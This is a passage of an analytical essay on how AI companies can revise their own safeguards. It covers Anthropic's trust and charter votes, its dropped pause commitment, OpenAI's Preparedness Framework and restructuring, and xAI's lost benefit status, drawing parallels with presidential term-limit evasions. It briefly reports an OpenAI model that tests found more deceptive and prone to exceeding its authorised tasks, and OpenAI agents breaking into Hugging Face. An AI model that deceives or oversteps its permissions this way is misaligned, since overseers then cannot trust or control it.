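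An empty seat could have a similar effect. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties on the board. One of the trust's seats had been vacant since May, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. If the other directors had split three to three while that seat was empty, Amodei would have had the deciding vote. A drafter who gives a guardian a majority of one should also specify what happens while a seat is vacant.

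This mechanism supports a limited version of Mowshowitz's conclusion: founders and employees acting together can keep the trust from controlling the board. It does not show that they can abolish Class T or rewrite its rights. That depends on the terms for ending the share and on which holders must vote for it. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", which suggests that employees have a role beyond one board seat, but the phrase could equally mean that they help defend the trust's rights or help remove them. Until someone can point to the clause, we can rely only on the power over the designated seat.

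### The override before the listing

The trust's protection has changed at least twice since its early days. Anthropic's original account of the trust mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large the supermajorities had to be. The newsletter post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* identifies the rule as the "Transfer Approval Threshold" in the company's charter, which the post's writer obtained from the State of Delaware.

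There was more than one path to changing the text, and the required share of votes rose over time. Longterm Wiki, whose fact records are machine-made and need checking against the charter, describes an early path that required 75% of shareholders' votes. The general requirement was later 85%, and a separate path included the consent of 75% of the founders' voting stock. The newsletter post treated the thresholds as moderately important news but still raised the concern that the trust might turn out to be powerless. Other sceptics pointed out that a supermajority is a weak safeguard if a few large investors own most of the stock.

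loops found that the September 2026 charter no longer let other shareholders overrule the trust. The company could convert Class T into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and presumed that the agreement let some large majority of shareholders do so. loops also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing to give the founders special votes, and it did.

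Nothing suggests that any of these changes broke the rules in force at the time, and the trust entered the listing with the right to elect four of the seven directors, which Zinner dates to February 2026. Under the early charter, the danger to the trust came from investors who might collect a supermajority. Investors in the listed company can't do that, because the largest hold stock without votes and the rest can never outvote the founders. The trust is now very well protected from anyone who wants to buy control of Anthropic, but less protected from the people who run the company.

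### Counting the votes

How easily the founders can win a general vote depends on the majority required. If the threshold is a percentage of all voting power, the founders start with 50.1% and must get the rest from the Class A votes, which make up the other 49.9%. For a two-thirds majority, they need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes.

The founders would begin with some of those votes because they also own Class A stock. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. He reports that 847 million Class N shares are about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of these as non-voting shares, so the founders own roughly a seventh of Class A. That adds about seven percentage points to their 50.1% of the vote. This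 estimate is rough, and the founders' share will fall as they give stock away.

| Majority required | Share of Class A votes needed in addition to Class F | Share needed from other Class A holders, if the founders own a seventh of Class A |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | None | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% | 22% |
| Three-quarters | 50% | 42% |
| 85% | 70% | 65% |

The first row is Delaware's default for a charter amendment. Two-thirds and three-quarters are common supermajorities in company charters, and 85% comes from the earlier override. An auditor should replace these examples with the majority that Anthropic's current charter and trust agreement require for Class T.

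These results can change a good deal depending on whether the required majority is of all outstanding shares or only of votes cast. Many small investors never vote. If all outstanding shares count, their unused votes are in effect votes against the change, which helps the trust. If only votes cast count, their absence helps the founders. For example, if holders of 60% of Class A voted, a two-thirds majority of votes cast would require only about 11% of the participating Class A votes in addition to Class F, instead of 33%.

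The other detail is whether Class A votes separately. If a change to the trust needed two-thirds of Class A voting as its own class, the Class F share wouldn't help the founders, who would start with a seventh of the votes instead of 57%. This is the Philippine senators' problem again, but here it would work in favor of outside shareholders. A separate vote would not necessarily help the mission, though, because an investor who thinks the trust is costing money might gladly vote to remove it.

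A separate employee vote would also make it harder for the founders to change the text. How much harder depends less on the percentage required than on whether employees would ever vote against the people who run the company.

### A check on the trustees or a way out for the founders

One argument for an override is that the trustees answer to nobody outside the trust. Sitting trustees choose new ones, and shareholders can't vote them out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report from just before the filing, describes the trust as an opaque body that can fill the board and block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. If the trustees became careless, or fell under the influence of a government or a rival, someone would need the power to correct them. A constitution without an amendment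 clause would have the same defect, and a serious mistake would probably lead to a crisis.

Supporters of the arrangement can add that employees are well placed to use this power. They know the technology, many joined because of the mission, and Class E stock gives its holders no money. The founders have promised to give away most of their fortunes, so they have less to gain from abandoning the mission than ordinary owners would. The override also requires two groups to agree.

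But the trust exists to keep Anthropic to its mission when the people running it, including the founders, would prefer something else. Letting founders and employees override it together is like letting a president and the civil service amend the constitution if both vote for it. Managers hire the employees, promote them and decide their pay. Class E stock may pay employees nothing, but they usually own other stock whose value depends on the business. There is no evidence that Anthropic's staff would be less loyal to their chief executive than OpenAI's staff were in 2023, and a chief executive who expected to lose the employees' vote would presumably resolve the dispute before it was held.

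The trustees also seem less dangerous than the first argument assumes. Popular AI notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. A bad trustee can still do serious harm by helping to choose bad directors and giving bad advice, but the founders' three directors would remain on the board, and all seven directors would owe the company the same legal duties.

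On balance the objection is the stronger argument, at least for disputes between the trust and the founders. There has to be some way to correct the trustees, but the known mechanism requires consent only from people inside the company, who may all want the same thing once the limit starts to work against their interests. Requiring the agreement of one outside body that the founders neither appoint nor pay would keep the remedy for bad trustees and make it much harder to use against good ones.

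## Check whether the company can rewrite its own safety policy

Changing Anthropic's charter takes a shareholder vote, and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto an ordinary amendment that would harm their rights. Neither protection covers its safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees can object to the change but can't block it. This is like a presidential term limit that the cabinet could amend, though the comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because the trust elects most of its board.

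### Who approves a change, and who hears of it first

Opponents of a constitutional amendment usually get some warning, but Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect. In 2025 it still promised to publish changes before they took effect. It keeps a log of what changed, usually with a few sentences of reasons, and posts a marked-up copy for most of the smaller revisions.

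The policy doesn't require the company to delay a looser rule until the next model, so the board could relax a safeguard in the morning and the company could release a finished model under the looser rule that afternoon.

The trustees do have a veto over one kind of decision. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a risk that rivals have already created, both the board and the trust must approve it. But this veto is part of the safety policy, so the board could delete it after merely consulting the trust. A drafter who gives a guardian a veto should put it in a document that nobody can amend without the guardian's consent.

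OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it last replaced in April 2025. Under the framework, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, so it has the same sort of indirect control as Anthropic's trust.

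Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), was the first to appear without a press release, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewers thought the update improved the framework overall, but they found its new governance section thin and its accountability to outsiders limited, since the framework still relies on Google's own judgment.

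Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have promised to delay a looser rule until its next model. Of the three companies, Anthropic gives outsiders the best record for spotting changes, but insiders approve the changes at all three.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. Five of the revisions came between February and July 2026.

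| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubles the interval between full tests to six months; replaces fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model is safe enough |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the security standard for dangerous models |
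| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unilateral commitment to pause; adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises a weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; limits who must see unredacted Risk Reports |

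Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and version 3.2 gave the trustees new powers. But the most important change removed the pause.

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards at each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

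These versions had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic had thus widened the exception well before it dropped the promise itself.

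In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs. It now writes of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that all the competitors who will have one can contain the risk. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" pausing.

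Semafor reported that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. Anthropic's board could always change the old policy, so it never bound the company that firmly.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The organisers of a November 2026 statement against Anthropic also cite the policy change. Nothing suggests that Anthropic broke its procedure for changing the policy. Critics object that the change goes against the purpose of the rule, as they usually do when a president amends a term limit.

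Two smaller changes in spring 2025 show how a company can weaken a rule without changing its central promise. In March Anthropic stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds didn't come in neat groups. That may be true, but a company that writes a test late may already have a model that would fail it.

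In May Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, the rules against theft of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The standard had covered theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 protections.

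Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument may well be sound, but Anthropic made the change a week before the standard first applied, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the old wording.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework announced in April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

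OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Suppose its safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60. OpenAI could block 61 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it gets weaker as rivals get worse, because anyone refused by OpenAI could use the rival's model. Every other developer could make the same argument, so one careless company could lead the whole industry to weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly better than that company's.

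Anthropic's commitments also depend on rivals, but Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about them. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. Companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models. OpenAI's clause is better drafted for this situation, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in place when the evidence is poor, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay doesn't begin.

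The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which applied the framework to a new model on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Anyone auditing the rewritten framework should check that it still contains all four conditions.

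That new model, Astra, also exposed a gap in the 2025 framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical, the framework's highest risk level. Under the framework, the company had to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were Critical. OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September it declared Astra its first Critical model and described the safeguards it would need.

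OpenAI had therefore gone from suspecting a problem to adopting a set of safeguards in under four weeks, while an important model was waiting. The timing looks suspicious, but some of the new rules were expensive. OpenAI now requires monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

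### The case for rules that companies can revise

AI companies wrote their first safety policies knowing little about how to test for the dangers they had in mind. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in computing power. A year later Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. In April 2026 and again in July, it revised its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and it still writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that could never change its 2023 rules would still be running tests that its own scientists no longer trusted.

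Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause is that if one company stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that the company that stopped would lose access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research, and with that access much of its influence over the industry.

A rule that nobody can follow may also damage other rules. If a company promises a level of security it can't achieve, it will eventually break the promise, and people will have less reason to believe its other promises. But dropping a promise can also reduce trust. Mowshowitz writes that after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, some observers concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

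Ginsburg and colleagues make a similar case for treating term limits as defaults, but a president who wants to override one has to win over many people who are free to refuse. A company approves changes to its own safety policy, so the parallel supports letting it change the policy only with someone else's consent.

Ignorance is a good reason to rewrite a test or a threshold, but a much weaker reason to remove the consequences of a model crossing the threshold. The argument about competition is stronger, but it would have applied in 2023 too, because Anthropic already had powerful rivals. A promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when they were close behind.

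Events since February 2026 also suggest that a company can pause alone, at least for a while. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

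Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations of Claude to become overwhelmingly capable, roughly as he supposes, the waiting periods would total just 84 days.

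A defender could reply that six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended halt, and that the argument about competition was always about long pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be built safely. So the company seems willing to accept some of the disadvantages of slowing down, but not to promise in advance that it will. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

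### Telling a fair revision from an evasion

Four questions help to separate the two. They are an inference from the record of presidents, not an established test.

1. How close was the rule to taking effect? A company can see a threshold coming long before outsiders can, so the count should start from the first sign that a model was near it.
2. Who gains from the change? If the company bears the cost, as OpenAI did with its monitoring, evasion is unlikely.
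3. Does something else now serve the original purpose? Rwanda's new constitution shortened the presidential term, but it also let Paul Kagame stay much longer.
4. Who outside the company agreed beforehand? Their agreement counts for more if they were free to refuse and had nothing to gain.

Two of Anthropic's changes show how this works. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy, in October 2024, extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic also decided to drop the pause.

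| Question | Longer testing interval (2024) | Dropped pause (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How close was the rule? | Anthropic had just missed the deadline, but had finished the tests | Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that it was getting harder to rule out a key threshold |
| Who gained? | Mainly the staff who run the tests | The company, which can keep developing models |
| Is the purpose still served? | Largely: a large increase in computing power still triggers a full test | Partly: reports and outside reviews replace a duty to stop |
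| Who outside agreed? | Nobody with a power to refuse | Nobody with a power to refuse |

The longer interval is on the whole a fair revision, even though Anthropic missed a deadline and then moved it. The company disclosed the lapse, along with three others, and gave a plausible reason for the change, which was that the short deadline had led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. A model that failed a test would still have faced the same consequences. The drawback is that a developer can now improve a model considerably in six months.

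The dropped pause commitment does worse. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds. That threshold was for models that could do the work of its junior researchers. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for junior research work, though it covers the risk of misaligned models separately.

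In Anthropic's favor, it explained the change openly and added real disclosure duties, and nobody has identified a model that the old promise would have stopped in February. But reporting can't replace a halt unless someone who reads the reports can stop the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its current AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the current policy, meeting that threshold requires a delay only in the situations that depend on rivals. On these four questions, the February change looks more like an evasion than a fair revision.

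An honest company could still fail the question about outsiders, because no outside body currently has the job of approving such changes. This weakness in the design of safety policies makes evasion easier and makes it harder to prove that a revision is fair.

### When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's own standards can stop a release even when the company is free to change them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

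OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI gave up a planned product in a close race when it made this decision, which is good evidence that internal standards can matter. It is weaker evidence that they will last. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and releasing a more deceptive model so soon could have seriously harmed the company. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and could have changed either.

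Some of OpenAI's rules were still unwritten. On 28 September, the day Reuters ran its story, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety evidence a developer should have before continuing a major training run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. The closest presidential parallel is the American two-term custom, which lasted only until Franklin Roosevelt decided to run for a third term.

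### What California and the European Union require

Laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act now make part of this voluntary practice mandatory. GovAI notes that the companies' own policies served as a foundation for these laws.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

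This lets an outsider punish a company that ignores its own rules, but it does much less about a company that changes them. The developer chooses the thresholds, the safeguards and whether the framework includes a halt at all. Nobody has to approve a revision, and the public may not learn of it until up to a month later. Anthropic's voluntary promise to publish revisions by the date they take effect is stricter. The $1 million penalty is also small. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

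The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter in some ways. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. When a company that has signed changes its framework, it must explain how and why, and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, within five business days of confirming the change. The public may see only a summary.

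Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped, except that a regulator oversees compliance. The company still chooses the level of acceptable risk and can revise it. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers to order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

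Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California law and the EU code, while keeping its voluntary Preparedness Framework as its main approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also covers statutory requirements in separate compliance documents.

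There are innocent reasons for this. The laws use their own definitions, and a company may want to promise more than they require. But it means an auditor has to find out which document contains a promise before asking whether the law protects it. If a promise to pause appears only in the voluntary policy, a company could delete it without changing its legal framework.

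## Check whether the whole document can be replaced

A company that can't change a clause may still be able to leave behind the document that contains it. It can merge into a new company, convert to another legal form, or sell its business to an affiliate with a different charter. A president using the fresh-start route similarly argues that terms served under an old constitution don't count under a new one.

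The argument starts from the ordinary legal principle that new rules normally apply to the future and not to the past. Versteeg and colleagues classify all eight uses of the argument since 2000 as successes, but only seven kept the president in office. The exception was in Senegal, where the constitutional court accepted Abdoulaye Wade's argument and allowed him to run. Riots broke out, and he lost the 2012 election to Macky Sall, who had campaigned on respecting term limits.

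Replacing a constitution can be easier than amending it, because many constitutions have strict rules for amendment and none for replacement. Rafael Correa of Ecuador lacked the votes in Congress for an amendment, so he called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. Research that Versteeg and colleagues cite finds that countries are more likely to replace a constitution that is hard to amend, which fits Dixon and Landau's warning about blocking amendment.

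Few presidents try to replace the whole constitution, probably because an assembly that can rewrite everything is hard to control. Robert Mugabe called for such an assembly in Zimbabwe and ended up with the country's first presidential term limits. When Colombia's constitutional court told Álvaro Uribe that he would need a new constitution to run for a third term, he left office rather than seek one.

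### Peru, Togo and Russia

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 under a constitution that barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. In April 1992 he illegally closed Congress with the army's support. Later that year Peruvians elected a new assembly, which his supporters controlled, and it wrote a constitution that allowed one immediate re-election. Voters narrowly approved it in 1993, and Fujimori won again in 1995.

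That should have been his last consecutive term even under the new rules. But in 1996 Congress passed what it called an "authentic interpretation" of the constitution, under which his first term didn't count because it had begun before the constitution existed. Three judges of the constitutional tribunal held that the law couldn't apply to him, and Congress dismissed them. Fujimori won a third term in 2000, but a corruption scandal forced him from office within months.

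Peru's new constitution helped Fujimori twice, first by removing the ban on immediate re-election and then by restarting the count of his terms. His third term fits the survey's finding that no president since 2000 has ignored the constitution outright, but the constitution he relied on existed only because he had broken the previous one eight years earlier.

The drafters of Bolivia's 2009 constitution tried to prevent a reset by including a transitional clause under which earlier terms would count, and Evo Morales had reportedly promised not to run in 2014. In 2013 the constitutional court nevertheless decided that his first term didn't count. Versteeg and colleagues write that the legality of this was never seriously in doubt, but the transitional clause makes that hard to accept.

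Togo's president, Faure Gnassingbé, escaped his term limit without restarting the count of his terms. As Grothe and Vaughan describe, the National Assembly adopted a new constitution in 2024 that replaced the presidential system with a parliamentary one. Gnassingbé, in power since his father's death in 2005, became president of the Council of Ministers, a new post with sweeping executive powers and no term limit. The old limit had applied to the presidency, which still exists but is now largely ceremonial.

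Vladimir Putin reset his term count in 2020 without replacing Russia's constitution. The amendments capped a president at two terms but excluded terms already served, so Putin can stay in office until 2036. This is legally safer than Fujimori's method because the text authorises the extra terms and nobody has to interpret it. The effect is the same, and an auditor who looks only for new documents would miss it.

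### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice since it filed its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) in Delaware. The original company was a nonprofit without stock, so it had no shareholders to pay.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. OpenAI said in its announcement (partly reproduced by Longterm Wiki) that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff and knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. It called the new structure a "capped-profit" company, and the cap applied to employees as well as investors. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the operating agreement, under which the company's duty to its mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

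OpenAI announced a second restructuring in December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. This plan resembled Togo's change of system. The nonprofit would have kept its name and its board, but the power to direct OpenAI would have moved to a company it didn't control.

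After pressure from campaigners and two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. On 28 October it completed the recapitalisation, which replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock. The table draws mainly on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Term | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit managed it | The nonprofit alone appoints the directors |
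| Removal of directors | No separate company board to remove | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes |
| Mission or profit | The mission came first | The mission comes first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
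| Microsoft's rights to the technology | Excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Include it, until 2032 |

The nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors, which is an important check on other shareholders. They can remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the nonprofit picks the replacements. The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these terms among the conditions for the state's approval.

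OpenAI gave up two other parts of the old structure. It exchanged the profit cap for stock, and it no longer reserves AGI for the nonprofit to govern. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft now has access to models that reach AGI, once an independent panel has verified that they do.

### The profit cap in numbers

The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*. In 2021 Sam Altman said the cap was down to single digits, apparently meaning the one for new investors. A cap of eight times, for example, would limit the return on $10 million to $80 million.

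The post also cites 2023 reports in *The Information* and *The Economist* that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change, so the claim rests on press reports, though both publications are serious ones.

If the increases compound, a cap of 100 times the investment doubles in 3.8 years and reaches 1,000 times in 12.6 years. The maximum return on a $10 million investment would grow from $1 billion to $2 billion by about the end of 2028, and to $10 billion during 2037. If "20% a year" instead meant 20% of the original cap, the cap would double in five years and take 45 to grow tenfold. Anyone drafting a limit that changes over time should specify whether the changes compound.

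A rising cap may never take effect, even if nobody abolishes it. Suppose an early investor's stake was worth 50 times its cost at the start of 2025 and then grew by 30% a year. It would reach a fixed cap of 100 times its cost in under three years, but it would take almost nine to reach a cap that started at the same level and rose by 20% a year. If the stake grew by 20% a year or less, it would never reach the rising cap.

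How much the nonprofit lost in the exchange depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose all investors and employees together could receive at most $1 trillion under their caps, an invented figure, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed the caps. The table leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake, its right to extra shares and any dilution from new stock.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share with a fixed cap | With caps ten times as high | With 26% of the stock |
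|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0 | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $0 | $2.6 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $10 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

With a fixed cap, the old claim is worth more than the new one once OpenAI pays out about 1.35 times what the caps allow. So the nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse if it earns the unprecedented sums the cap was meant for. If the caps had really been growing by 20% a year, the old claim would have been worth much less than it looked.

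### Whether the nonprofit got a fair exchange

OpenAI's main argument is that it needs a great deal of capital, and that ordinary stock makes it easier to raise. The company's value rose from about $500 billion in October 2025, implied by the 26% stake being worth about $130 billion, to $852 billion the following June, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). But investors had been buying capped interests for years, and nobody can tell how much OpenAI could have raised with higher caps for new investors only.

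The other argument is that the nonprofit gets its money sooner. Under the old structure it would have received most of its money last, if at all. OpenAI now says the nonprofit has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit's stock was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and $1 billion is under 1% of its wealth. This argument will be much stronger if the nonprofit also spends the money early.

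Critics reply that the profits above the cap already belonged to a charity that exists to benefit the public. Not For Private Gain would accept the exchange only if the new stake and share rights were worth about as much as the nonprofit's old stake and its claim to those profits. Otherwise, it calls the deal "a loss for the public, for whose benefit these funds were promised". OpenAI's own forecast supports the critics. In its 2019 announcement, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If that was still realistic in 2025, a 26% stake was a low price for what the nonprofit gave up.

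The right to extra shares makes up for some of this. The nonprofit receives more stock if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which takes growth of about 16.6% a year. That is slower than the cap's reported growth, so an investor who was below the cap in 2025 could see the shares rise tenfold and still owe the nonprofit nothing under the old rules. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get. Critics also worry that rewarding fast growth gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when it should be cautious.

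The answers to the four questions for telling a fair revision from an evasion are mixed here. OpenAI's value had roughly tripled from $157 billion in the year before the recapitalisation, so at least the lower caps were probably close to taking effect or already exceeded on paper. Investors gained from the change, and the cap's original purpose is now only partly served.

OpenAI got far more outside consent for its restructuring than any company has for rewriting its own safety policy. Two attorneys general could have gone to court, and Delaware's hired its own financial adviser to study the deal. They won real concessions, so the restructuring was a gamble for OpenAI, as a constitutional assembly is for a president. On the whole, it looks like a lawful replacement that exchanged the most valuable part of the old promise for something large and more certain but worth less. Outsiders can't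 tell how much less without knowing the caps and the share terms.

### How xAI lost its public benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that, according to state records, the company had given up this status by May 2024. Few people seem to have noticed at the time. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) still studied xAI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company that had written public aims into its governance.

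xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. By then there was no public benefit duty left for a merger to end. An auditor who had examined only the merger documents would have found nothing wrong, so it is worth going back to the company's first charter and following every change since.

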